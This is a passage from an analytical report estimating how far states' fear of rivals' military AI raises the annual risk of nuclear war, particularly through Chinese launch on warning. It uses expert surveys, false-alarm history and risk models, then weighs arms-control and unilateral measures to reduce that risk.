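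## How much do these shifts raise the annual risk of nuclear use?

Fear of a rival's AI probably adds only a little to the annual risk of nuclear use, but the uncertainty is enormous. For example, one plausible set of assumptions about China adopting launch on warning puts the added risk due to fear of AI at 0.0018 percent a year. A more pessimistic set puts it at 0.4 percent, which would more than double the total risk of nuclear catastrophe that experts estimate. The evidence fits the lower end better, mainly because the pessimistic set assumes too many false alarms during crises.

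### What to multiply

For each state and each change of posture,

added risk = P × s × Δr

where P is the probability that the state makes the change, s the share of that probability due to fear of a rival's AI, and Δr the rise in the annual chance of nuclear use if it does. Adding up the results for every state and change gives the AI-attributable increase, the part of the rise in risk that would be absent if states did not fear their rivals' AI.

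The share s must be measured against a world in which nobody has this fear. Suppose China has a 60 percent chance of adopting LOW and would have a 51 percent chance if it did not fear American AI. Then s is 9/60, or 15 percent. If fear of accurate missiles would have led China to the same decision anyway, s is zero, even if China sincerely fears AI. Fear of AI may also bring a decision forward without changing it. If it leads China to adopt LOW now instead of in three years, it accounts for three of the next 20 years of added risk, or 15 percent.

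The sum should exclude AI dangers that don't depend on fear of a rival's AI. For example, Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that present AI systems could amplify leaders' cognitive blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. A leader's own AI could do this even if the leader didn't fear a rival's.

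Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the terms are independent, and these are not. A government frightened enough to adopt LOW because of AI is probably also more likely to believe an alarm. Suppose China is equally likely to be frightened or calm. If it is frightened, the AI share is 40 percent and the chance of launching on a false alarm is 10 percent. If it is calm, the figures are zero and 2 percent. Multiplying the averages gives 20 percent × 6 percent = 1.2 percent. The correct average is half of 40 percent × 10 percent, or 2 percent, because the calm case contributes nothing. Multiplying the averages therefore misses two-fifths of the risk.

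Adding up the risk from each change can overstate the total. China can't launch on warning unless warheads are already mounted on its missiles, so an analyst who adds separate estimates for launch on warning and higher alert may count some of the same danger twice.

The reciprocal fear that Schelling described also links the two sides' risks. If one side takes precautions after a false alarm, its rival's reaction could seem to confirm the alarm, according to a page published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation.

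### How high is the risk already?

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report the largest survey of experts on this question in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. They also collected earlier surveys. The table converts each median answer to an annual risk.

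| Who estimated | Event | Chance over the period | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | At least a tenth of humanity killed by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | More than 10 million killed by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
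| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

Much of the variation comes from asking about different events. The 2005 question covered any nuclear attack, including one by terrorists, while the 2022 question required hundreds of millions of deaths. But people also disagree about the same event. In 2024, the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study of how far experts and skilled forecasters agree, and treats their disagreement as some indication of the uncertainty.

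Estimates based on history tend to be higher. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2018) considered three routes to nuclear war over 66 years: a crisis, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalated. Using Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating probabilities with evidence, he put the expected chance of nuclear war over the period above 50 percent, or about 1 percent a year. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 sets only a loose upper limit on the annual risk. If that risk had been 3.6 percent, the world would still have had a one in 20 chance of avoiding nuclear war until now.

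For Chinese posture, the risk of nuclear war between China and the United States is a better comparison than the world total. Experts in the 2024 survey typically attributed 10 to 15 percent of the total risk of catastrophe to that pair. This implies a risk of roughly 0.03 percent a year, or about 0.006 percent using the superforecasters' estimate of the total.

Williams and colleagues also asked participants how their forecasts of catastrophe would change if ballistic missile submarines became easier to detect, a scenario close to what governments might fear from a rival's AI. The median participant would not change their forecast. Many others would, but they disagreed about whether to raise or lower it. This is some evidence against a large effect, although participants may not have considered how governments would change their posture in response.

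### The record of false alarms

Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, describes an inadvertent war as one that begins when a country misreads an event, such as an exercise or a malfunction, as an attack or a provocation. Four false alarms are especially well known:

- **November 1979.** An operator at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, mistakenly fed a tape simulating a nuclear attack into the live system, as *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) recounts.
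- **June 1980.** A faulty computer chip made American warning displays show missiles that did not exist.
- **September 1983.** Soviet satellites reported five American missile launches. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a siren sounded and a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike". Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged the alarm to be false.
- **January 1995.** Russian radars picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine. The warning reached Russia's leaders, who decided not to launch.

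Most false alarms end much sooner. In the American system, operators investigate a signal from one sensor in a "missile display conference". If a different kind of sensor confirms the signal, they hold a "threat assessment conference". NORAD calls a "missile attack conference", which brings in the president, only if it then has high confidence that the attack is real.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, report that each year from 1977 to 1983 there were 43 to 255 conferences at the first level and either zero or two at the second. No conference at the third level is publicly known. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler treat Petrov's alarm as roughly equivalent to the second level and the Norwegian rocket to the third.

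These figures suggest two rates for serious false alarms. The United States had six second-level conferences in seven years, or 0.86 a year. The four famous alarms happened over 17 years in two countries, or about 0.12 per country per year. NORAD stopped releasing its figures in the mid-1980s, and public sources probably miss some close calls, as Bennett points out. A new Chinese system could be more reliable than 1970s computers, or its operators could be less experienced.

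Alarms are also harder to dismiss in a crisis. Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the political situation, and that any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. If intelligence already pointed to war, one faulty sensor could be enough to produce that confidence. NORAD was also prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor during a crisis as a sign of attack. A military that feared AI-assisted hacking would have more reason to treat a lost sensor this way, and could then mistake an ordinary breakdown for the start of a war.

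### Three models of accidental war

#### Wallace, Crissey and Sennott

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) asked if officers could rule out a false alarm before leaders had to decide whether to launch. They combined a model of the warning and launch sequence with NORAD's data. They estimated that if both superpowers adopted launch on warning in a crisis, which they thought likely, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

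The reasoning depends on a race between two times. If officers take y minutes on average to explain an alarm, and leaders have w minutes to decide, a common assumption is that

chance the alarm is still unexplained = e^(−w/y)

Barrett and colleagues use 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of y, the average time taken to resolve an alarm. From 1977 to 1983, the United States averaged about 143 first-level alarms a year, so a 30-day crisis would bring about 12. The chance that at least one alarm outlasted the deadline would be about 4 percent if leaders had 20 minutes each time, and 49 percent if they had 10. That chance would therefore rise greatly if a rival could delay warnings by 10 minutes, or if leaders believed it could.

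The 50 percent is the chance of an unexplained alarm during a crisis, not the chance of war, because leaders facing such an alarm could still wait. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott also did not estimate how often crises happen. If one such crisis happened every 50 years, and leaders launched in response to one in ten of these alarms, the annual risk would be 2 percent × 50 percent × 10 percent, or 0.1 percent.

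#### Hellman

Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, published an estimate in 2008 that doesn't use false alarms at all. He broke one route to war, a crisis over Cuba, into four steps. His course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains them:

1. **Something happens that could cause a crisis.** He counts three such events in 50 years, or 6 percent a year.
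2. **It becomes a major crisis.** One of the three did, which gives 2 percent a year.
3. **Someone uses a nuclear weapon.** He puts this at 10 to 50 percent, which gives 0.2 to 1 percent a year.
4. **Full-scale nuclear war follows.** He again uses 10 to 50 percent, which gives 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year.

The third step is the most debatable. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 between one in three and even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy put them at about 1 percent. Hellman gives Bundy's figure little weight, because the Americans didn't know that Soviet submarines had nuclear torpedoes or that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to think Bundy was too confident, but it doesn't establish 10 percent as a minimum. With Bundy's figure and the lower value for the last step, the result falls to 0.002 percent a year.

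Hellman calls his range a lower bound because it leaves out every other route to war. It is a lower bound only if his four estimates are not too high, and they rest largely on one crisis. His later chapter in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* gives a total risk of about 1 percent a year. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compares the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, which is also about 1 percent a year with a six-chamber revolver. He thought the war had raised the risk to that of playing once a year, or 17 percent, which is far above most other estimates.

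#### Barrett, Baum and Hostetler

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents the most detailed of the three models. The model uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to combine to cause a failure. For an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, a false alarm has to occur, officers have to pass it up to the leader, and the leader has to launch. Each input is a range instead of a single value, and a computer drew from these ranges 10,000 times.

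The average estimate was 2 percent a year and the median 0.9 percent, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. If leaders would launch on a false alarm only during a crisis, the average falls to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent. The average exceeds the median because a few combinations of inputs produce a very high risk.

The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch. For crises, the researchers found no relevant case and treated every value from zero to 100 percent as equally likely. For calmer times, they used the Norwegian rocket, which caused an alarm but no launch. From that one case, their formula gives an average launch probability of one in three for the next alarm. They acknowledge that such methods are better at giving a range than a best estimate. They also say that some inputs are probably too high, while the model leaves out many other ways for war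 to start.

The model is more useful for comparing postures. If both countries took their forces off alert half the time, in a way the other side couldn't detect, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 percent. Moving both countries' submarines away from each other's coasts would lower it to 0.3 percent by giving leaders more time to decide. The first result implies that the risk rises roughly in proportion to the time forces spend ready to launch on warning, and China's forces would be starting from almost no time in that state.

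### Two cases for Chinese launch on warning

The two cases below combine a false-alarm rate with judgements about China. A "serious" alarm looks enough like an attack for officers to consider alerting the leadership. Both cases assume that China would launch on a false alarm only during a crisis.

| Input | Low case | High case | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious false alarms a year | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
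| Share that fall in a crisis | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| Share of those that lead to a launch | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| **Added annual risk if China adopts LOW** | **0.02%** | **1%** | **50** |
| Chance that China adopts LOW | 60% | 80% | 1.3 |
| Share of that chance due to fear of AI | 15% | 50% | 3.3 |
| **AI-attributable increase per year** | **0.0018%** | **0.4%** | **about 220** |

None of the inputs differs by more than a factor of five, but together they produce a 220-fold difference. Most of it comes from how dangerous launch on warning would be, which varies by a factor of 50. China's intentions and motives together account for the remaining factor of 4.4. Studying how Chinese officers handle alarms would therefore improve the estimate more than further debate about why China built its silos.

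**The false-alarm rates** are reasonable. Both lie between the 0.12 a year suggested by the famous alarms and the 0.86 of the American conferences.

**The share of alarms that fall in a crisis** looks high in both cases. If alarms came at random, a share of 5 percent would mean China and the United States were in crisis for 18 days in an average year, and 20 percent would mean 73 days. The crises in Barrett and colleagues' model take up about half a day in an average year. A war over Taiwan could make US-China crises more common. The median expert in the 2024 survey gave a 25 percent chance that China would invade by 2030, or about 5 percent a year. If each invasion meant three months of crisis, these crises would take up a little over 1 percent of the time.

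Alarms may be more frequent in a crisis because there are more missile movements and exercises to misread. Crises that take up about 1 percent of the time could account for 5 percent of serious alarms if alarms were about four times as frequent as usual, or 20 percent if they were about 20 times as frequent.

**The chance that a false alarm leads to a launch** is the hardest input to check, because none ever has. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's average for a crisis was 50 percent, but that applies only to alarms that the warning centre has found convincing and that have reached the leader. If one serious alarm in ten got that far, the chance of launch per serious alarm would be 5 percent, which is within the range used here.

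An AI share of 50 percent is difficult to defend, because China began building its silos before the current wave of AI, and silos alone are a reason to want launch on warning. Even 15 percent is based on judgement, not measurement.

A middle case might have 0.3 serious alarms a year, with 5 percent of them in a crisis and 5 percent of those leading to a launch, a 70 percent chance of adoption, and a 20 percent AI share. Multiplying these gives an added risk of about 0.01 percent a year, or one in 10,000. If only 1.2 percent of the alarms fell in a crisis, the added risk would be 0.0025 percent a year.

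#### Comparison with the existing risk

In the low case, the increase due to AI is less than 1 percent of the total risk that experts estimate and about 4 percent of the total that superforecasters estimate. In the high case, the increase is larger than the experts' total and eight times the superforecasters' total.

The high case also implies that LOW would add 1 percentage point a year to a US-China risk that experts put at around 0.03 percent. If LOW is that dangerous in China, American and Russian forces should have been very dangerous for decades, and the experts' total is far too low. Someone could believe this, and Hellman's estimates lend it some support. But it would be inconsistent to use the high case for the increase and the experts' figure for the baseline.

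A small increase may still be too large to accept. According to *Hellman analysis of 1957 Army report on acceptable risk*, the US Army suggested in the 1950s that the acceptable chance of a hydrogen bomb going off within the United States was one in 100,000 a year. The low case is nearly twice that, and a Chinese launch would probably be much worse than one accidental explosion.

### Other ways the risk could rise or fall

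The two cases cover only false alarms under Chinese LOW. Fear of AI could also lead to accidents, unauthorised launches and pre-emption, and it could make Russia or the United States more willing to launch on weak evidence. But a force that is harder to destroy might lower the risk. The ranges below are rough judgements, tied to published figures where possible.

| Change | Chance of the change | AI share | Effect on annual risk if it happens | AI-attributable part |
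|---|---|---|---|---|
| China mounts 300 more warheads (accidents) | 30–60% | 10–40% | +0.0007 to 0.015% | +0.00002 to 0.004% |
| China delegates launch authority | 2–15% | 20–60% | +0.02 to 0.5% | +0.0001 to 0.045% |
| China readies its forces earlier in a crisis (pre-emption) | 50–80% | 10–40% | +0.002 to 0.25% | +0.0001 to 0.08% |
| Russia or the United States launches on weaker evidence | 5–20% | 10–40% | +0.002 to 0.2% | +0.00001 to 0.016% |
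| China's forces become harder to destroy | 90% | 10–30% | −0.002 to 0.01% | −0.0002 to 0.003% |

**Accidents.** The median expert in the 2024 survey put the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion somewhere by 2030 at 1 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.05 percent, or about 0.18 and 0.009 percent a year. The United States, Russia and China together deploy about 3,600 warheads, so mounting 300 more in China would raise the number by 8 percent. If accidents rise in proportion, the added risk is tiny. The median participant also thought that an accidental explosion would not change the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, and some thought it might shock governments into taking more care. A force new to handling mounted warheads might have more accidents than this assumes, but even ten times as many would add less risk than the top of the range for delegation.

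**Delegated and unauthorised launch.** According to Hellman's handout, the Soviet defence ministry drafted an order in September 1962 that would have let General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, use battlefield nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded and he lost contact with Moscow. The defence minister never signed it, but Pliyev was almost certainly physically able to use the weapons anyway, because locks that prevent unauthorised use were not yet widespread.

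On 27 October, at the height of the crisis, Pliyev's deputies had a few minutes to act and could not reach him, so they shot down an American U-2 spy plane without the permission their orders required. Officers under the same pressure could have used a nuclear weapon without permission. On one Soviet submarine, the captain reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him out of it. Hellman considers around 25 percent a reasonable estimate of the chance that the captain would have fired it.

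The table assumes a serious crisis in 2 to 5 percent of years, and a 1 to 10 percent chance that officers with delegated authority would launch wrongly. The estimated risk is small because China's Communist Party is unlikely to delegate launch authority. Delegation may be more likely in North Korea or Pakistan, but the evidence that fear of AI is driving it there is too limited to estimate how much of the risk comes from that fear.

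**Pre-emption.** According to Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, the motives for using nuclear weapons first include a belief that an attack is coming and a fear of losing the weapons. AI that could find launchers would strengthen both motives. Conventional fighting could make this worse. *Escalation through Entanglement* warns that non-nuclear weapons increasingly threaten satellites and command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A state that lost such a satellite might mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear attack.

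The wargame with a cyber weapon was too small to rule out a 5 percent chance that a vulnerable state would use nuclear weapons. The top of the range is therefore based on 5 percent, and the bottom on 0.1 percent.

**Weaker evidence in Russia and the United States.** The low estimate raises the superforecasters' chance of an inadvertent launch anywhere, about 0.02 percent a year, by a tenth. The high estimate raises Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's median of 0.9 percent by about a fifth. Neither government has announced such a change.

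**More survivable forces.** The table is based on the assumption that the US-China risk would fall by a third, from either the experts' 0.03 percent or the superforecasters' 0.006 percent, if China were more confident and the United States less tempted to strike first.

The total is about 0.002 percent a year at the low end and 0.54 percent at the high end, with LOW accounting for most of both. But the largest reduction from survivable forces, 0.0027 percent, is greater than the low total. Fear of AI could therefore slightly lower the risk of nuclear war if it leads China mainly to protect its weapons and LOW is about as safe as the low case assumes.

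### From one year to twenty

If the annual risk r stays the same, the risk over 20 years is

1 − (1 − r)^20

| Estimate | Per year | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese LOW, low case | 0.0018% | 0.04% |
| Chinese LOW, middle case | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Chinese LOW, high case | 0.4% | 7.7% |
| All changes together, high end | 0.54% | about 10% |
| Total risk of catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.05% | 1% |
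| Total risk of catastrophe, experts | 0.25% | 4.9% |

The formula slightly overstates the high case, because China decides whether to adopt LOW once rather than every year. In the high case, there is a 40 percent chance that fear of AI causes the change, followed by a risk of 1 percent a year for 20 years, for a total of 7.3 percent. If China waited ten years to adopt LOW, the added risk over the 20 years would be roughly half that.

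Small differences in annual risk add up over decades. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* calculates that an annual risk of 0.04 percent leads to a one in 33 chance of nuclear use by 2100, while an annual risk of 1 percent makes nuclear use by then more likely than not.

Nuclear risk is also concentrated in crises, so a constant annual figure describes it poorly. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than a tenth of all the nuclear risk of the past 66 years, though it was only 0.13 percent of the time. Similarly, LOW in China might add almost no risk over 20 years without a serious crisis over Taiwan, and a single month of crisis could account for nearly all of the added risk.

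Scouras's *Reflections* reviews case studies, expert judgement and risk models, and concludes that no single approach is enough. Combining them here still doesn't give a reliable number, because no data exist on how leaders with a launch-on-warning posture behave when an alarm goes off in a crisis. The calculation can't settle whether fear of AI adds 0.002 or 0.02 percent a year, so it can't show that this fear is now a leading cause of nuclear risk or that it can safely be ignored.

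It is more reliable for comparing remedies. In the high case, persuading China that American AI is harmless would remove at most 0.4 percentage points of annual risk. Making a launch on a false alarm five times less likely would remove 0.32 points of that risk, plus another 0.32 points of the risk from Chinese launch on warning that is unrelated to AI. Better handling of alarms would therefore prevent more wars than reassurance about AI, even if fear of AI caused half the risk from launch on warning.

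## What could stop fear of AI from driving posture?

Governments have promised several times to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but they have promised almost nothing about AI that could find or disable those weapons. An agreement to limit such AI would be hard to verify, because it would restrict software, or equipment that militaries also need for conventional wars. A threatened state can do more on its own, mainly by hiding its forces better and giving its leaders longer to decide.

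### What governments have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) describes the agreement in one sentence, which doesn't define control. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called the agreement the first such statement by the two countries. Su and colleagues report that officials from states without nuclear weapons objected to the principle in private, saying it might seem to legitimise nuclear use as long as a human ordered it.

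The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament and its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its 191 parties review it every five years, and the 2026 review ended on 22 May without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the failure largely to a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme.

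By then the passages most relevant to AI had already been cut. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft mentioned human control over nuclear weapons and measures against "interference in communications and command and control", but the last draft mentioned neither. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that several states had wanted stronger wording on AI. InDepthNews (2026) says Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in command systems, while Flatoff and Kimball describe all five nuclear powers working together to remove specific disarmament commitments. So even if the Americans and Iranians had settled their dispute, the conference would have produced nothing on AI beyond encouragement to discuss new technologies.

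American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls these the two countries' first AI dialogue, although the 2024 readout had already mentioned one. When Xi visited Washington that month, the two governments promised another round by November and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement. She sees them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand and contact each other.

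Trump, Xi and Putin then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The last of the four points in their statement, published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". It also promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but sets no date and doesn't mention AI. The five recognised nuclear powers had used the same words in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders announced no arms control talks, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

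The day after Trump and Xi discussed military AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is broader than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

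### What human control leaves out

A promise of human control does not protect the share of a country's weapons that would survive an attack, the share whose crews would receive orders, or the share that would get past defences. Suppose American software finds every Chinese launcher, a general draws up a plan to destroy them, and the president approves it. The United States has kept its promise because humans made every decision, but China still loses its launchers.

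A promise that only humans will decide to launch nuclear weapons addresses the fear that a rival's machine might start a war by mistake. In Schelling's terms, it would lower the chance of a mistaken attack but not the advantage of surprise. The promise also rules out fewer dangerous postures than it seems to. A government could keep it while planning to launch on warning of an attack, or while letting a colonel launch if he loses contact with the capital, because a human would still make the decision.

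Definitions would help only a little. The 2022 American nuclear policy, which Su and colleagues quote, promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. That promise covers more than the launch order, but a rival cannot inspect an American command post to see whether officers question the software's output. Perry World House adds that governments find it easy to disavow AI that launches weapons by itself, but have made no formal commitment to renounce it.

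### Pledges not to attack command networks

States could promise not to attack each other's NC3, whether by hacking, jamming or bombing. The wording dropped from the treaty review was a step toward such a pledge. The pledge would address the fear that is hardest to check by satellite and most likely to make a government delegate launch authority.

No inspector could confirm that a state was keeping the pledge. The best evidence of a breach would be malware the defender found in its own network, and the intruder could say it was only spying. That might be true, since the same access can be used to read messages or to block them. A state could therefore cheat by planting malware in peacetime and leaving it inactive. It would be most tempted to break the pledge in a crisis, as the wargame with a cyber weapon suggested.

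The state with the best hackers would give up the most under the pledge. A state that sends nuclear orders and ordinary military messages over the same satellites would benefit most, because the pledge would protect both. In a conventional war, that state's opponents would object to the protection of its ordinary messages. The pledge would be fairer if each state moved its nuclear communications onto separate satellites and told the others which ones they were, though it would then have to trust the others not to target those satellites.

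The pledge could still have some value without verification. An officer who wanted to plant malware in a rival's NC3 would need approval to break a promise his president had made. If the rival found the malware, the broken promise would do the intruder more harm than being caught in ordinary spying. But a planner who doubts the rival's word has no reason to rely on its pledge when deciding how many links to build.

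### Limits on hunting submarines and launchers

Two navies could agree to keep their submarine hunters out of each other's home waters. To catch a violation, China, for example, would have to detect quiet American submarines in the Yellow Sea, and a navy that could do that reliably would need the agreement less. Large sensor networks are easier to find because Chinese ships could look for the detectors, but a better way of processing sonar data would leave no trace. Su and colleagues mention an Australian, British and American project, disclosed in December 2023, to track Chinese submarines by applying AI to sonar data.

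An agreement confined to home waters would benefit China and Russia most at first, since they keep their missile submarines near home and the United States would have to stop looking for them there. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, which argues for putting some missiles on trucks in case AI and better sensors expose American submarines. If that fear grows, the United States may eventually want limits too, but this agreement would not protect its submarines in the open ocean.

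Rules of conduct are more modest and more likely to be adopted. Su and colleagues suggest building on a 1972 Soviet-American agreement on incidents at sea and a voluntary 2014 code that China, Russia and the United States have joined. New rules could cover how underwater drones behave near crewed submarines. Both crews would know if a drone came too close, although each might blame the other. Both navies would gain from avoiding collisions, but the rules would not stop a drone from following a submarine at a safe distance.

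For **mobile launchers**, the obvious step is to limit radar satellites, because more frequent passes leave a launcher less time to move. A cap that kept the gap between passes near today's 30 minutes would be easy to check, since anyone can count satellites, but countries could easily evade it by buying images from commercial companies. Neither the American nor the Chinese military would like the cap, because the United States would lose its best means of watching North Korean launchers and China would lose its best means of watching American aircraft carriers.

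A limit on the weapons that would destroy the launchers looks more practical. Finding a launcher is much less useful if the nearest suitable missile is half an hour away. The treaty on land-based intermediate-range missiles that the United States left in 2019 set such a limit, and inspectors had something large to look for. A state could get around a new treaty by putting missiles on ships and aircraft. China, which never joined the old treaty, would probably refuse equal limits because it relies heavily on land-based intermediate-range missiles for a war over Taiwan. Under a narrower deal, the United States would keep these missiles out of range of China's launcher bases, and it would get less in return because China would concede less.

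### Notification, hotlines and technical exchanges

Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow tell each other at least a day in advance when they will test long-range missiles. Satellites detect the launches anyway, so a state can hardly hide one, and neither side loses much by giving notice. China and the United States could do the same and include tests of missile interceptors, even those in orbit. That might prevent some false alarms if the notice reaches the right people. Norway had told Russia about its 1995 rocket, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Notification does little about AI itself, because satellites can't detect a test of tracking software.

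The new channel for AI incidents could help when a state finds malware or loses a satellite and wants to know whether an attack has begun. Su and colleagues cite the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 and a 2013 American-Russian link for cyber incidents as models. A hotline is less useful once missiles seem to be in the air, because a government would deny attacking whether or not it had.

Technical exchanges on survivability would address fear of being disarmed more directly. American experts could tell their Chinese counterparts which kinds of concealment still work. Su and colleagues point to past cooperation between nuclear powers on coded locks that prevent unauthorised use, which shows that rivals can sometimes help make each other's weapons safer. But concealment is harder to discuss than locks, which don't reveal where a weapon is. The Americans would lose the ability to find missile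 trucks if they explained how they do it, and the Chinese would help them look by explaining how the trucks are hidden.

China could test American advice on its own launchers, but it could not tell whether the Americans had left out their best method. The discussions would therefore have to stay on general subjects, such as how to protect a radio network from hackers. China and other states with vulnerable forces would gain, but the United States would lose some of its ability to limit damage in a nuclear war, so a Pentagon that still wanted that ability would refuse.

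### Guarantees built into chips

Some researchers hope to verify what AI does by building checks into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with an extra processor, sealed against tampering, that could prove what the chip had computed without revealing the data. The processor could also block forbidden work. Rival states would design it together, or each would supply one and the chip would lock if the two disagreed.

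Aarne and Petrie consider using this for a "sovereignty guarantee", a promise not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. They think missile defence would be relatively easy to restrict, since an earlier treaty restricted it without special chips. But verifying that a state was not inventing some unforeseen way to disarm its rivals would mean monitoring its entire research system, which they call extremely challenging.

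A state could cheat by tampering with chips, making unregistered ones, or reporting some as lost and moving them to a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors test one finished device in 1,000. If a state had tampered with n devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999^n

The chance of detection is 63 percent for 1,000 devices but only about 5 percent for 50. This kind of inspection suits the training of the most advanced AI fairly well, because that takes huge numbers of chips. Searching satellite pictures for trucks may take far fewer chips, so a system that caught secret training runs could still miss the software that a missile commander fears.

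The leading state would prefer a sovereignty guarantee, because it could keep most of its lead. A state that is behind would want broader limits on AI. Aarne and Petrie argue that if it waited until someone invented a new way to disarm it, it might be too weak to bargain. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making AI chips, so Washington currently has little reason to offer such limits.

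Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to argue that both sides might still keep such an agreement. Suppose winning an AI race is worth 1.5 times as much to a state as the present balance of power, and breaking the agreement first gives it a 75 percent chance of winning. If losing is worth nothing, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 times the present balance. A chance of catastrophe of about 11 percent would cancel the gain. The result depends on governments believing a race is that dangerous and valuing victory only a little more than the present balance. A government that expected victory to be worth three times as much as the present balance would break the agreement unless it put the chance of catastrophe above 56 percent.

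Perry World House expects that such an agreement, if made now, would remain relevant for years despite rapid progress in AI, because militaries absorb new technology slowly. Cyber weapons are an exception, because a small team can build one quickly. Perry World House also notes that companies have already published some of their standards for testing AI, which negotiators could cite without exposing military secrets.

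### What a state can do alone

Concealment, backup communications and longer decision times don't depend on a rival's honesty, and they protect against its intentions as well as its software. Concealment and backup communications need to come first, because a leader who expects to lose the silos and the command links within half an hour has a reason to launch early. If some launchers are well hidden and several independent links would survive, the leader risks much less by waiting.

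A few more minutes to check an alarm could prevent a disaster. If officers take 3.5 minutes on average to explain a false alarm, as Barrett and colleagues assumed, about 5.7 percent of these alarms would still be unexplained after ten minutes, and 1.4 percent after 15. A government can gain that time by speeding up the first report to the leader, or by ruling out a launch until a second kind of sensor confirms the attack. China has the most to gain, since it is still writing the procedures for its new warning system.

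In a September 2026 editorial for the Arms Control Association, Daryl Kimball proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic blocks that would stop AI in command systems from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. A state could install firebreaks without waiting for talks. Kimball also wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Rivals could not verify either change, but both would reduce the risk of accidents even if no one else believed they had been made.

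A state that hides its launchers also hides how many it has, and a worried rival may assume the number is high. That could be a serious problem if the United States and China ever negotiated limits on their forces. One answer is to gather the launchers at a base on an agreed day so that inspectors can count them, then disperse them again.

### The case against restraint

Supporters of American counterforce argue that a rival's doubts are useful. If Chinese leaders cannot be sure their weapons would survive, they may be more careful about attacking Taiwan. Reassuring them could make a conventional war more likely and weaken allies' trust in American protection. General Cotton made a version of this argument when he argued for keeping adversaries uncertain.

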